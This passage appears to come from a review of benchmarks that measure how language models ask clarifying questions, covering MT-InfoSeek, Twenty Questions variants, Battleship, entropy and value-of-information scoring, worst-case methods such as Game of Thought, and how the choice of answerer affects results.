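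Three questions is the worst case, and a lucky question can end the game sooner. Only the shark has gills, only the dolphin doesn't lay eggs and only the penguin has feathers, so one question can be enough to identify any of these three. The turtle is the only animal that requires all three questions. Huang and colleagues say it is the penguin, but this is a mistake, because a question about feathers is enough to identify it.

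Suppose the questioner learns that the animal has no gills and lays eggs, then answers "turtle". The answer may be right, but a penguin also fits those facts, so the session fails on final sufficiency. If the questioner had also asked about feathers, the session would have passed, even if the questioner had then named the wrong animal.

MT-InfoSeek uses three protocols. In the first two, which cover only logic problems, the model reads a problem and either estimates *k* or picks the whole minimal sufficient set at once. In the third, the model questions an answerer over several rounds, normally asking for one fact per round, and decides when to stop. In logic, mathematics and gene regulation, the answerer is a program, so it makes no mistakes about the rules.

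### Judging in advance what is missing

Models could estimate *k*, the number of missing facts, as any number from 0 to 4 or reply "not sure". They mistook an incomplete problem for a complete one in only 0.6% of cases, but were much worse at judging how much was missing. GPT-5 gave the right number in 93.5% of problems with one missing fact, 50% of those with two and 25.5% of those with three. No model exceeded 52% at *k* = 2.

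Most of the errors were underestimates. The problems with *k* = 2 give the fairest test, because two of the available numbers are too low and two are too high. On average, the models underestimated more than four times as often as they overestimated.

Picking the right facts was even harder. When models could choose up to four facts without knowing *k*, none found the exact set in more than 40% of problems at *k* = 2 or 20% at *k* = 3. Telling them *k* helped only modestly. Gemini-3-Flash's success rate rose from 22% to 34.5% at *k* = 2, while GPT-5's fell from 17.5% to 16.5% at *k* = 3.

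GPT-5's accuracy gain was far larger at *k* = 1, from 31% to 58.5%, but this came from picking fewer unnecessary facts rather than from getting better at identifying the decisive one. Without being told *k*, it had included the decisive fact in 64.5% of its picks, usually along with others it didn't need. When told that it could choose only one, it dropped the extras and sometimes the decisive fact as well.

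Exact-set accuracy is strict, since getting two of three facts right scores zero. About 97% of the logic problems also have several minimal sufficient sets, with an average of about eight. Huang and colleagues chose one set for each problem and didn't let the questioner ask for the alternatives. This choice had only a small effect on the multi-round sessions. When they drew new sets for the *k* = 3 problems and retested four models, final sufficiency changed by at most 7.2 percentage points, and most of the differences were no larger than those between repeated runs.

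### Questioning over several rounds

The logic results below are for models from 2025 and early 2026. The first three columns of figures show the percentage of sessions that reached final sufficiency. "Kept asking" is the percentage of sessions in which the model asked for more information after it had enough.

| Questioner | *k* = 1 | *k* = 2 | *k* = 3 | Right answers, *k* = 3 | Rounds, *k* = 3 | Kept asking, *k* = 3 |
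|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100 | 97.5 | 95.5 | 97.3 | 4.7 | 81.5 |
| gpt-oss-120B (high effort) | 97.8 | 94.0 | 90.3 | 95.3 | 5.1 | 81.5 |
| GPT-5-mini | 98.3 | 90.8 | 85.8 | 93.5 | 5.5 | 79.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 96.8 | 84.3 | 75.8 | 87.5 | 4.7 | 66.8 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 94.5 | 60.3 | 40.5 | 67.5 | 2.8 | 27.0 |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 92.3 | 61.0 | 38.0 | 69.8 | 3.2 | 29.0 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 71.0 | 49.0 | 27.5 | 61.8 | 3.7 | 23.3 |

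GPT-5 named the right three facts in advance in fewer than one problem in five, yet it obtained enough information in 95.5% of sessions at *k* = 3. Over several rounds, it could read each reply before choosing the next question, and it could ask for more than the minimum, which it did most of the time. Final sufficiency does not penalise needless questions, so it favours a model that asks a lot.

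Gemini-3-Flash was better than GPT-5 at spotting a single decisive fact. At *k* = 1, it picked exactly the right one in 69.5% of problems, even without being told *k*. But it asked few questions, stopping after 2.8 rounds on average at *k* = 3, where most of its sessions ended without enough information.

The final-answer scores in the table make the weaker models look better than they were. Each logic problem appears once with "true" as the answer and once with "false", so a guess is right half the time. At *k* = 3, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking had enough information in 27.5% of sessions. If it answered all of those correctly and guessed in the other 72.5%, it would be right in about 64% of sessions. It scored 61.8%. The same calculation comes within three points of the reported score for every model in the table, so the differences in final answers on these logic problems come almost entirely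 from the questioning.

In logic and gene regulation, spreading questions over several rounds usually worked better than asking the same number all at once. A reply can show that one line of reasoning has failed, and the questioner can then try another. In mathematics, a missing number is needed whatever the other numbers turn out to be, so waiting for a reply before asking the next question helps less. Limiting models to one question per round there often led them to stop early and guess.

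### Stopping too early

The models that stopped early did so even though Huang and colleagues' prompt warned that the initial facts were insufficient and that the model had to ask questions before it answered. When they removed this warning, final sufficiency in logic fell by 14 percentage points for Qwen3-4B-Thinking but hardly changed for GPT-5-mini. People who make incomplete requests don't usually add such a warning, so the weaker models may stop even sooner in ordinary use. *ClarifyMT-Bench* also found that most of the ten models it tested tended to answer too soon in open conversation.

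To find out how much early stopping mattered, Huang and colleagues rejected any answer the model gave before it had asked *k* questions. The model chose its own questions and could stop after *k* of them, whether or not they had been useful. The results for logic problems with *k* = 3 were as follows.

| Questioner | Final sufficiency, free to stop | Final sufficiency, at least three questions |
|---|---|---|
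| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 27.5% | 53.2% |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 56.0% | 65.7% |
| gpt-oss-20B (high effort) | 81.8% | 82.5% |
| GPT-5-mini | 85.8% | 88.7% |

Requiring a minimum number of questions nearly doubled the score of Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, so early stopping accounted for much of its poor result. It still fell short in almost half of its sessions, which suggests that it also chose poor questions. The gains for gpt-oss-20B and GPT-5-mini were too small to distinguish from chance. Rejecting an answer also signals that the model needs more information, a hint it wouldn't get in ordinary use. Both Qwen models asked more questions than the rule required.

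A poor first question hurt results less than stopping early did. Huang and colleagues compared sessions in which the first question asked for a fact in the minimal sufficient set with sessions in which only the second did. In logic problems with *k* of 2 or 3, the difference in final sufficiency was at most 10 percentage points for all 14 models, and at most 5 for 12 of them. The comparison leaves out sessions in which the second question also missed, so it shows only that a model can recover from one wasted question if the next one is useful.

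A model was more likely to recover if, in its written reasoning before the first question, a larger share of the facts it considered asking about belonged to the minimal sufficient set. General remarks that more information was needed had almost no connection with recovery. This fits the results for estimating *k*, where nearly every model noticed that something was missing, so noticing it didn't distinguish good questioners from bad ones.

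### Gene networks and equations

The rankings changed on problems about gene regulation. In these problems, each gene is either active or inactive, and rules determine its next state from the current states of other genes. All the genes update together at each step until they settle into a stable pattern. The questioner sees the rules, the possible stable patterns and some of the starting values. It can ask for other starting values, and it must predict either the whole stable pattern or the final state of one marker gene. The problems come from 38 published models of real gene networks.

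GPT-5's final sufficiency for the whole pattern fell from 95.6% at *k* = 1 to 62.8% at *k* = 4. Gemini-3.1-Pro had done poorly in logic, but its score here fell only from 99.2% to 90.6%. At *k* = 4 it asked for four values on average, so it didn't stop early here. A model's score in one subject therefore doesn't reliably predict its score in another, even when both tests use the same definitions and the same kind of answerer.

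The marker-gene problems contain the clearest case of guessing. At *k* = 4, Qwen3.5-35B asked fewer than one question per session on average, and it never obtained enough information. It still predicted the marker gene correctly 48.5% of the time, because there were only two possible answers.

Guessing rarely works in mathematics because there are many possible answers. Most models solved the extended versions of QuestBench's equations almost perfectly, so Huang and colleagues generated harder ones with longer chains of calculation and irrelevant quantities. GPT-5-mini still obtained everything it needed in every session, even with four numbers missing, and Gemini-3-Flash did so in 98.8% of sessions with four missing. The smaller Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking did so in only 46.3% of sessions with one number missing and 26.4% with four. With one missing, it asked 0.46 questions on average, so it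 answered more than half of the problems without asking anything.

### The order of questions in medicine

In medicine, the value of a question often depends on an earlier answer. Huang and colleagues give the example of a patient with arm pain. The questioner first asks where the pain is worst. The patient says it is in the hand, so the questioner asks whether the fingers change colour in the cold, which would suggest Raynaud's, a circulation disorder. They don't, so the questioner asks whether a finger clicks or catches painfully when it bends. It does, and the diagnosis is trigger finger. If the pain had been worst in the forearm, the questioner would have needed to ask different questions.

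The medical part of MT-InfoSeek contains 59 such decision trees, taken from textbooks and clinical guidelines. The makers hide the last *k* findings on one path through a tree, and the model has to reach the diagnosis or recommendation at the end. The model sees a list of permitted questions and possible recommendations but not the tree, so it has to rely on its own medical knowledge. In most versions, the list also contains questions that belong to unrelated conditions.

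Final accuracy fell as more findings were missing. With ten unrelated questions on the list, Gemini-3-Flash reached the right recommendation in 85.6% of cases at *k* = 1 and 77.5% at *k* = 4, while GPT-5 did so in 74.5% and 65.6%. Asking for all the missing findings was the best predictor of success, and asking for them in the guideline's order was generally the next best.

GPT-5-mini's results at *k* = 3 show the effect of order. It obtained all three findings in 121 sessions. It reached the right recommendation in 82% of the 61 sessions where it followed the guideline's order and in 62% of the 60 where it didn't.

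Huang and colleagues' comparison doesn't establish their conclusion that asking in the wrong order reduces accuracy, because the models chose the order themselves. A model that knows the guideline is likely both to ask in the right order and to interpret the findings correctly. A further experiment fits this explanation. When GPT-5-mini received the text of all 59 decision trees, its overall accuracy at *k* = 3 rose from 55.7% to 88.4%. In sessions where it obtained all three findings, it was right 97.9% of the time when it followed the guideline's order and 93.3% when it didn't. The second group had only 15 sessions, so the remaining gap could easily be chance. To isolate the effect of order, researchers would have to give the same model the same findings in different orders.

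### What the constraint format leaves out

*k* can be computed only from a fixed list of facts, and its value depends on which facts are on the list. In the animal game, the three permitted questions make *k* equal to 3. If the questioner could also ask whether the animal was a fish, a mammal, a bird or a reptile, that one question would always settle the answer, and *k* would be 1. In most real conversations, *k* can't be computed because nobody has listed every question that might be worth asking.

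MT-InfoSeek also counts all questions equally, however hard the answers are to get. One of its decision trees, for pelvic pain, includes how long the pain has lasted, the result of a pregnancy test and the findings of a laparoscopy, in which a surgeon inserts a camera into the abdomen. Each of these counts as one question. A doctor would ask several extra questions to spare a patient the operation, but MT-InfoSeek would score that as less efficient.

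Every problem also has a definite goal, a complete set of rules and a set of available facts that settles the answer, so only values are missing. A real traveller may not have decided whether speed matters more than price, or may forget to mention that their employer bans a certain airline. Asking for the day and the budget wouldn't reveal either gap. Sometimes no one has the missing information, and a good questioner has to recognise that more questions won't help.

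Final sufficiency also gives no partial credit. A questioner that has narrowed a hundred possibilities to two gets the same score as one that has ruled out none. The measure requires a predefined list of facts, so Huang and colleagues don't use it for Twenty Questions, where models make up their own questions.

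## Scoring questions by how much uncertainty they remove

Information gain measures how much each round reduces uncertainty, so a model can get credit for partial progress. To calculate it, researchers need a list of candidates and a probability for each, and they have obtained these in very different ways.

### Entropy and information gain

Entropy, which Claude Shannon introduced in 1948, expresses uncertainty in bits:

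$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

Here *p<sub>i</sub>* is the probability of candidate *i*. When *N* candidates are equally likely, the formula reduces to log<sub>2</sub> *N*, so eight candidates give 3 bits of uncertainty, two give 1 bit and one gives 0 bits.

Realised information gain is the drop in entropy after a particular answer. Expected information gain is the average of the possible drops, weighted by the probability of each answer, so a researcher can calculate it before anyone replies. In "On a measure of the information provided by an experiment" (1956), the statistician Dennis Lindley proposed this average as a measure of an experiment's value.

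Suppose that eight animals are equally likely. A question whose answer is "yes" for four of them leaves four candidates either way, so it yields exactly 1 bit. A question that names a single animal yields all 3 bits if the answer is "yes", which happens one time in eight. Otherwise it leaves seven candidates and yields only 0.19 bits. Its expected gain is 1/8 × 3 + 7/8 × 0.19 = 0.54 bits. Scoring by realised gain would give a lucky guess three times the credit of the even split, even though the guess has the lower expected gain.

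Wrong answers reduce the gain. Grand, Pepe and colleagues (2025), in *Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?*, give a formula for yes-or-no questions when the answerer gets a fraction ε of its answers wrong:

$$\text{EIG}_\varepsilon = H_b(\varepsilon + (1-2\varepsilon)p) - H_b(\varepsilon)$$

In this formula, *p* is the probability that the true answer is "yes", and *H<sub>b</sub>*(*x*) is the entropy of a yes-or-no event with probability *x*. The first term is the uncertainty about which answer the questioner will hear, and the second is the part of that uncertainty caused by the answerer's mistakes.

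If 10% of answers are wrong, the even split yields 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits. For the question that names one animal, the chance of a "yes" rises from 12.5% to 20%, and the gain is 0.72 − 0.47 = 0.25 bits. This error rate therefore cuts the information from either question by about half.

### Forty cities

Guess My City, which Pedrozo and colleagues published in January 2026, has the simplest kind of candidate list. The hidden city is one of the world's 40 most populous, so the game starts with log<sub>2</sub> 40 = 5.32 bits of uncertainty. After each round, a language model removes the cities that the answer rules out. If the answer to "Is the target in Asia?" is "no", it removes every Asian city. The question's score is the realised information gain, which is the number of bits by which the answer reduced the uncertainty.

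Each questioner played 120 games, three for every city. In one version it saw the remaining candidates in every round, and in the other it saw only the earlier questions and answers.

| Questioner | Step-by-step reasoning | Won, list shown | Won, list hidden | Bits per round, list shown | Bits per round, list hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Yes | 100% | 94% | 0.65 | 0.41 |
| Qwen3-8B | No | 77% | 8% | 0.42 | 0.17 |
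| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | Yes | 100% | 93% | 0.78 | 0.42 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | No | 100% | 10% | 0.70 | 0.14 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | No | 100% | 81% | 0.64 | 0.35 |

Step-by-step reasoning helped the Qwen models greatly when the list was hidden. The clearest evidence comes from Qwen3-8B, because Pedrozo and colleagues switched reasoning on and off in the same model, whereas the two 30B models are separate releases and may differ in other ways. Reasoning wasn't essential, though, since Llama-3.1-8B won 81% of its games without it.

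When shown the list, the best model needed an average of 7.1 rounds, including the round in which it named the city, compared with about six for perfect play.

Gain per round adds little information about games the questioner wins. Every won game removes all 5.32 bits, so the average gain depends only on the number of rounds. The measure is more useful for lost games, where it gives a puzzling result. With the list hidden and reasoning off, Qwen3-8B won only 8% of its games, yet its questions removed 4.95 of the 5.32 bits on average. By that count, the answers had usually left only one or two cities.

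One explanation is that the model failed to draw the right conclusion from the answers. Another is that the score was calculated from a list the model couldn't see. If Cairo is the only Egyptian city among the 40 on the list, a "yes" to "Is the city in Egypt?" reduces the measured uncertainty to zero, but a questioner without the list still has to consider other Egyptian cities, such as Alexandria.

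Pedrozo and colleagues also extracted the questions that the reasoning models considered before choosing one. With the list hidden, Qwen3-8B considered almost ten questions per round but chose the best of them only 19% of the time. "Best" here means the question that would have gained the most information given the actual city, so a low rate does not necessarily mean poor judgement. With the list shown, the best question that the 30B model considered would have gained 1.40 bits on average. No yes-or-no question can have an expected gain above 1 bit, so many of these questions must have scored highly because the less likely answer turned out to be true, and a sensible questioner would often have chosen a different one.

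### Hidden ships

Grand and colleagues used a version of the board game Battleship, in which ships are hidden on a grid of 64 squares. On each turn, the questioner either fires at a square or asks a yes-or-no question of a partner who can see the whole board. The questioner has up to 40 shots and 15 questions. Questions don't use up shots, but firing too early may waste a shot that a question would have saved.

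There are too many possible boards to list, so a program samples boards that fit the squares revealed so far. It gives more weight to those that also fit the earlier answers. A language model turns each question into a few lines of code, and the program runs the code on every sampled board. The weighted share of boards for which the code returns "yes" is the *p* in the formula above. Grand and colleagues set ε to 0.1, so the maximum expected gain is 0.53 bits.

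Forty-two people played 126 games in pairs, taking turns as questioner and answerer. Three language models then played 54 games each as questioner, with GPT-5 as the answerer. A question counts as redundant if its expected gain is zero. The targeting score combines the share of shots that hit a ship with the share of ship squares hit, up to a maximum of 1.

| Questioner | Expected gain per question | Redundant questions | Questions per game | Targeting score |
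|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.470 bits | 0.2% | 8.0 | 0.716 |
| People | 0.351 bits | 2.8% | 8.2 | 0.615 |
| GPT-4o | 0.296 bits | 14.6% | 14.1 | 0.450 |
| Llama-4-Scout | 0.242 bits | 18.5% | 14.9 | 0.367 |

GPT-5 asked more informative questions than people did and almost never asked one whose answer was already known. The two older models asked nearly twice as many questions and learned less from each. Llama-4-Scout tended to use all its questions early in the game, while people and GPT-5 saved some for later, when they could ask about ships they had partly found.

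Players who asked better questions also had better targeting scores, but questioning accounts for only part of the difference. A simple program that asked nothing and always fired at the square most likely to hold a ship scored 0.614, about the same as people who asked eight questions. Grand and colleagues also had a program choose the most informative of several questions that Llama-4-Scout proposed. This raised Llama-4-Scout's expected gain to 0.469 bits, almost the same as GPT-5's, but its targeting score rose only from 0.367 to 0.393, evidently because it couldn't turn good answers into good shots.

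### Properties instead of candidates

In *GuessingGame* (Hutson, Vennemeyer and colleagues, 2025), the questioner has 50 rounds to identify one of 858 everyday objects, such as an abacus. It has no list of the objects, and it can ask open questions, such as what the object is made of. *GuessingGame* tracks beliefs about the object's properties rather than its identity.

After each answer, a separate language model lists the properties that the answer supports and scores each one. If the answer is "It's shiny and metallic", it might give "metal" 0.9 and "steel" 0.7. A formula increases the weight of these properties and then rescales all the weights so that they add up to 1. The information gain is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far the new weights have moved from the old:

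$$\text{Gain} = \sum_c b_{\text{new}}(c)\,\log\frac{b_{\text{new}}(c)}{b_{\text{old}}(c)}$$

Here *b*(*c*) is the weight of property *c*. For comparison, Hutson and colleagues calculated a second measure with ConceptNet, a database of common-sense facts. This measure counts the objects that match at least one property implied by the answer.

An increase of one standard deviation in gain was associated with a 43% shorter expected game length on the first measure and a 19% shorter one on the second. Four people also played 160 games. The correlation between their average gain and game length was −0.95 for the two who wrote the study and −0.90 for the other two. For language models, the correlation ranged from −0.33 to −0.69.

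These figures are less impressive than they look, because the first measure mostly detects whether an answer brings up a new property. Suppose "metal" and "kitchen" each have a weight of 0.5. If the next answer supports "metal" with a score of 0.9, the printed formulas give a gain of 0.13 bits. If it instead supports "sharp", which nobody has mentioned before, with the same score, the gain is about 27 bits, because the formulas set the old weight of "sharp" to one trillionth. Telling 858 equally likely objects apart takes only 9.7 bits, so gains on this measure aren't comparable with the bits in the other tests. New properties also tend to run out as a game goes on, which would lower the average gain in long games even if the questions were just as good.

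Still, noticing whether a question opens a new topic can be useful. The gain fell sharply when a model asked several questions of the same type in a row, such as whether the object was made in Ohio, then New York, then Germany. Meta's Llama-3.3-70B identified the object in 39.4% of games when it could ask any question. When Hutson and colleagues banned consecutive questions of the same type, it succeeded in 80.0%. It rarely chose open questions, but when it had to ask them until it was ready to guess, its success rate rose to 97.4%.

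### A substitute pool for Twenty Questions

In MT-InfoSeek's version of Twenty Questions, the hidden target could be almost anything, so Huang and colleagues score the questions against a substitute pool of possible targets. They use two pools, one with 405 common animals, places, foods and objects, and one with 188 objects. The questioner never sees the scores.

The answerer can reply "yes", "no", or "pass" if neither quite fits. Asked whether a Christmas tree is a living thing, for example, the answerer might pass. After the game, a language model works out the answer to each question for every candidate in the pool. The scoring method then multiplies a candidate's probability by 0.98 if its answer matches the one given in the game, by 0.02 if its answer is the opposite, and by 0.50 if its answer is "pass", and rescales the probabilities. No candidate's probability ever drops to zero, so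 the right candidate can recover from a mistaken answer.

Huang and colleagues divide each question's expected information gain by the uncertainty that remains before it is asked, which makes early and late questions easier to compare. With eight equally likely candidates left, a question that splits them evenly removes one of three bits and scores 0.33. With two left, an even split removes the only remaining bit and scores 1.

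Models that asked more informative questions generally identified the target more often, although models with similar scores could differ widely in accuracy. The early questions removed most of the uncertainty. Later questions often removed little more, and the weaker models stalled sooner and with more candidates left. Models seem to establish easily that the target is an animal but have much more trouble telling apart the last few similar animals. "Pass" was also more likely to be the right reply to their later questions for many of the remaining candidates. Several stronger models did well despite asking such questions, because they could still get information from a "pass".

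The pool may partly explain the flattening. A question that separates the target from an object outside the pool gets no credit, even if the questioner had good reason to consider that object. The pool also has only 188 objects for 200 hidden targets. Unless some targets repeat, at least 12 are missing from the pool, and the score can't measure progress towards them.

To check the measure, Huang and colleagues showed one annotator 200 pairs of questions, each with the record of the game so far and the candidate pool. The annotator chose the question that would better narrow the possibilities. The choice matched the higher score in 153 pairs, or 76.5%, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Agreement rose to 86.5% when the annotator was most confident. The score therefore captures something that a person can recognise. But the study had only one annotator, so it doesn't show how often two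 people would agree. It also covered only rounds 2 to 8, so it provides little evidence about the late questions whose scores flatten.

### Even splits by the alphabet

*Playing log(N)-Questions over Wikipedia Abstracts* (Potash, 2026) tested newer models on a game with almost no room for inefficient questions. The questioner received a set of opening paragraphs from Wikipedia articles and had to identify which one was the target. It could ask only as many yes-or-no questions as it would need if each answer halved the remaining set, which meant 10 questions for the largest set, of 1,024 paragraphs. A second copy of the same model answered, seeing only the target and the question.

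In September 2026, Potash reported results for six models that each played 68 games. Claude Opus 5 won 28, while GPT-5.6 Sol, Kimi K3, Gemini 3.8 Flash, Grok 4.6 and GLM-5.3 each won between 45 and 56. Potash estimated the information per question from the share of "yes" answers, reasoning that a good question gets a "yes" about half the time. Across the six models, this estimate correlated with the number of wins at 0.88.

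Two weaknesses in the estimate make the correlation hard to interpret. First, a questioner that asked only questions it already knew the answers to would get the full score if half the answers were "yes". Second, the answerer's mistakes affect both of the correlated figures. Most of Claude Opus 5's failures came from wrong answers, nearly all of them a "no" that should have been a "yes". Each such mistake lowers the share of "yes" answers and also makes the questioner discard the target.

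The six models' opening questions got a "yes" in 22% to 49% of games. At 22%, a question yields 0.76 bits, compared with 1 bit at 50%. The shortfall was as large with 8 paragraphs as with 1,024, so the length of the text alone doesn't explain it. Potash suggests that the models follow a fixed template for a good question and don't check how evenly the question divides the set.

Only two models gained a full bit per question, and only those two split the set by title, for example by asking whether the title begins with a letter from A to M. Such questions score close to the maximum for information gain, but they don't show whether a model can find a meaningful difference between the candidates. They also wouldn't work in a medical diagnosis, because the patient doesn't know the name of the disease. Cui, Ling and Ng (2026), in *Game of Thought*, saw the same kind of question when they told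 models to split a list evenly, so they switched to a prompt that ruled it out.

### What information gain leaves out

Expected gain depends on the assumed probabilities as well as on the list. In the example with eight animals, naming one animal was a poor question because all eight were equally likely. If the dog instead has a probability of 50% and the other seven animals share the rest equally, "Is it the dog?" yields 1 bit, while a question that covers the dog and three other animals yields only 0.86 bits. Guess My City treats all the remaining cities as equally likely, so it would give a well-founded guess the same score as a blind one.

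These scores also measure only the gain from the next question. Suppose Anna and Ben are each free on either Saturday or Sunday, with even odds, and the questioner has to find out whether they can meet. Learning either person's free day leaves the chance that they can meet at 50%, so each question on its own has an expected gain of zero with respect to the answer, even though the two together settle it. A score based on sufficient sets would reflect that both facts are needed. Grand and colleagues point out that planning several questions ahead is possible in principle but generally takes far too much computation.

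The most serious omission is how much depends on the answer, since every bit counts the same. Suppose an assistant is booking a flight and doesn't know two things. The traveller is equally likely to want a window or an aisle seat, and the wrong seat is a nuisance worth €5. There is also a 10% chance that the traveller has to arrive by noon. If they do, booking the evening flight would cost them €200 more than the right booking. If they don't, booking the morning flight would waste €40.

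The question about the seat yields 1 bit and the question about the arrival time yields 0.47 bits, so the seat question scores higher on information gain. But if the assistant picks a seat without asking, the expected loss is only €2.50. If it doesn't ask about the arrival time, its better option is the evening flight, with an expected loss of 10% × €200 = €20. Asking about the arrival time is therefore worth eight times as much as asking about the seat.

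Value of information captures this difference. It is the expected value of the best decision after the answer, minus the expected value of the best decision without it:

$$\text{VoI}(q) = \sum_y P(y \mid q)\,V(b_y) - V(b)$$

*V*(*b*) is the expected value of the best available action given the current beliefs *b*, and *b<sub>y</sub>* stands for the beliefs after answer *y*. If every possible answer leads to the same decision, the question's value is zero, however many candidates the answer eliminates. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to Raiffa and Schlaifer in 1961 and Howard in 1966.

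They also subtract the cost of asking, which gives a rule for when to stop. If answering a question takes €3 worth of the traveller's time and patience, the assistant should ask about the arrival time but not about the seat. Information gain has no such rule, because it gives a positive score to any question that might reveal something.

Dong and colleagues tested the idea with two versions of Twenty Questions. The questioner earned 1 point for identifying one of 100 animals in the first version and 10 points for identifying one of 15 diseases in the second. If the candidates are equally likely, identifying the animal takes 6.6 bits and identifying the disease takes 3.9, so the game with the smaller reward requires more information.

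Scoring a test by value of information requires someone to decide what each outcome is worth and how much a question burdens the user, and people may reasonably disagree about both. It also requires the same probabilities as information gain, and Dong and colleagues get these by asking the language model itself. Because their method considers one question at a time, it would assign no value to asking Anna or Ben for their free day.

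### Scoring the worst case

Both measures are averages, so they can favour a strategy that usually works quickly but takes very long for a few targets. Cui and colleagues instead score Twenty Questions by the hardest item. An opponent picks the item that will take the questioner longest to identify, and the game ends only when a single candidate is left. Scoring by the hardest item requires no assumption about how likely each item is.

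Their smallest example has three items: "Oppenheimer", "Alan Turing" and "A Beautiful Mind". The questioner can ask whether the item is related to codes, whether it is a movie and whether it is a person. Each question gets a "no" for exactly one item. Whichever question comes first, one item takes one question to identify and the other two take two. An opponent who knows the order will pick one of the slower items, so the questioner always needs two questions. If the questioner chooses its first question at random, every item has a one-in-three chance of being identified by that question, and the average number of questions falls to 1⅔. All three questions have the same expected information gain of 0.92 bits, so a questioner that considers only information gain has no reason to randomize its choice.

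If the questioner can ask anything and the number of items is a power of two, always splitting the candidates evenly is the best strategy, even in the worst case. Questions that people would naturally ask often can't split the candidates evenly, so the best strategy on average may not be the best in the worst case. Cui and colleagues compared a method that searches for the highest information gain with Game of Thought, which optimises for the worst case. Both methods used GPT-4.1, and the table shows how many questions each needed for the hardest item in each set.

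| Method | 25 cat and dog breeds | 100 diseases | 136 everyday items |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 asks without help | 7.8 | 16.8 | 13.8 |
| Highest information gain | 9 | 13 | 11 |
| Game of Thought | 7.4 | 12.2 | 10.2 |

For the breeds, maximising information gain did worse than letting GPT-4.1 ask any question. Game of Thought's choices are partly random, so its figures are averages over ten games per item, and a single game could take longer.

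The gap widened when Cui and colleagues weighted each disease from 1 to 10 for severity and urgency and multiplied the weight by the number of questions. Lower scores are better, and the worst score was 110 for the method based on information gain and 78.3 for Game of Thought. The information-gain method did not use the weights to choose questions, so it could fail to identify a dangerous disease until late in the session.

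Preparing for the worst case can make ordinary cases slower, because the questioner may spend time on items that rarely occur. But in another test on the 100 diseases, with the open-weight model Qwen 2.5 72B, the two methods needed a similar number of questions on average.

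## How the answerer affects the scores

A questioner's scores depend partly on the replies it gets. In the hypothetical flight booking from Lisbon to Oslo, flight D is the right choice because the traveller can fly only on Saturday and spend at most €200. The table shows the results with four answerers, assuming the questioner always draws the correct conclusion from the replies.

| Answerer | Questions | Replies | Booking | Useful questions | True facts learned |
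|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | Day, budget | "Saturday"; "€200" | D (right) | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Wrong | Day, budget | "Friday"; "€200" | B (wrong) | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| Vague | Day, budget | "Late in the week"; "€200" | B or D (a guess) | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| Overly generous | Seat | "Window, and I can only fly on Saturday, for up to €200" | D (right) | 0 of 1 | 2 of 2 |

The wrong reply is the hardest to notice. Both questions have clear answers and only one flight fits them, so the session would pass a check for final sufficiency that didn't test whether the replies were correct. A vague reply gives the questioner a reason to ask again, although that uses up a round. With the generous reply, a questioner that asked only about the seat gets a perfect outcome score and full marks for the information it obtained.

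Test makers choose between four main kinds of answerer.

| Answerer | What it can measure | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Exact program | The choice of questions, with consistent and correct replies | Understands only questions in a set format |
| Model with fixed replies | Freely worded questions | Can pick the wrong reply |
| Free-form simulated user | Whole conversations, including partial and unclear replies | Can reveal too much or invent facts |
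| Person | How the model copes with real people | Slow, expensive and hard to repeat |

### Exact programs

*InteractBench* (Li, Shen and colleagues, 2026) collects 322 programming-contest problems with hidden information. A contestant's program must send a limited number of queries to the contest's own program, called the interactor. In one example, the interactor holds a row of eight zeros and ones, and the contestant's program must find the third zero by querying the sums of any stretches of the row it chooses. If the first four digits add up to 2, two of them are zeros, so the third zero must be further along.

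The language model writes the contestant's program in advance and never sees the replies, so it has to plan for every possible reply. In most question-asking tests, it can think again after each one. The best models in the August 2026 results, Gemini-3-Pro-Preview and GPT-5.2, both from late 2025, solved 55.4% and 54.2% of the problems on a single attempt.

Li, Shen and colleagues also ran a full-information control on 150 of the problems, in which the program received the hidden data at the start. GPT-5.2 solved 76.7% of these problems when given the data and 51.1% when it had to ask for it. When given the data, Qwen3-14B solved 18.0% without extended reasoning and 9.3% with it. When it had to ask, the order reversed, with 1.1% solved without extended reasoning and 5.6% with it.

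Poor questions explain only part of these gaps, because an interactor also rejects any message in the wrong format. Format and protocol errors accounted for 16% of GPT-5.2's failed runs, and another 10% exceeded the query limit. One program by DeepSeek-V3.2 failed before asking a valid question because it sent an invalid position number, whereas a person answering the questions would probably have asked what the number meant.

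Some interactors keep one secret throughout. Others, where the contest rules allow it, may change the secret during the session as long as it still fits every earlier reply. If eight animals are possible and the questioner asks "Is it the dog?", such an interactor can answer "no" and continue with the other seven, so the questioner can't win by a lucky guess. The opponent in Game of Thought has a similar effect by picking the hardest item.

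When the answerer is a program, bugs in its code can make its answers wrong. Language models drafted most of the interactors in InteractBench, and Li, Shen and colleagues tested each one on 45 submissions per problem: 15 correct, 15 incorrect and 15 deliberately altered to fail. After three attempts at automatic repair, 31 problems still needed a human expert.

### Models with fixed replies

An exact program can't interpret questions in ordinary language, so many tests use a language model as the answerer and limit it to a few replies, such as "yes" and "no". HiL-Bench, which tests whether agents ask for help while working, also uses fixed replies. This restriction stops the answerer from volunteering facts, but the answerer can still choose the wrong reply.

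In a check on annotated questions, AR-Bench's judge model was right 96% of the time. If it makes mistakes at the same rate when it answers questions, a session of 25 questions will contain one mistake on average, and about 36% of sessions will contain none.

Grand and colleagues tested 15 models as answerers in Battleship, using 931 yes-or-no questions from games between people. Accuracy ranged from 52.5% for GPT-4o-mini, barely above chance, to 92.8% for o3-mini. People scored 92.5%, excluding questions where the annotators disagreed about the answer.

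The models were less accurate on questions that depended on context, such as "Is it longer than 3 tiles?", where "it" is a ship from an earlier question. GPT-4o answered 72.8% of simple questions correctly but only 60.4% of context-dependent or vague ones. The best model, o3, answered 87.4% of the second group correctly. People's accuracy barely changed, from 92.8% on simple questions to 91.9% on the others. A questioner that follows up on earlier answers may therefore get less reliable information than one that repeats the full context each time.

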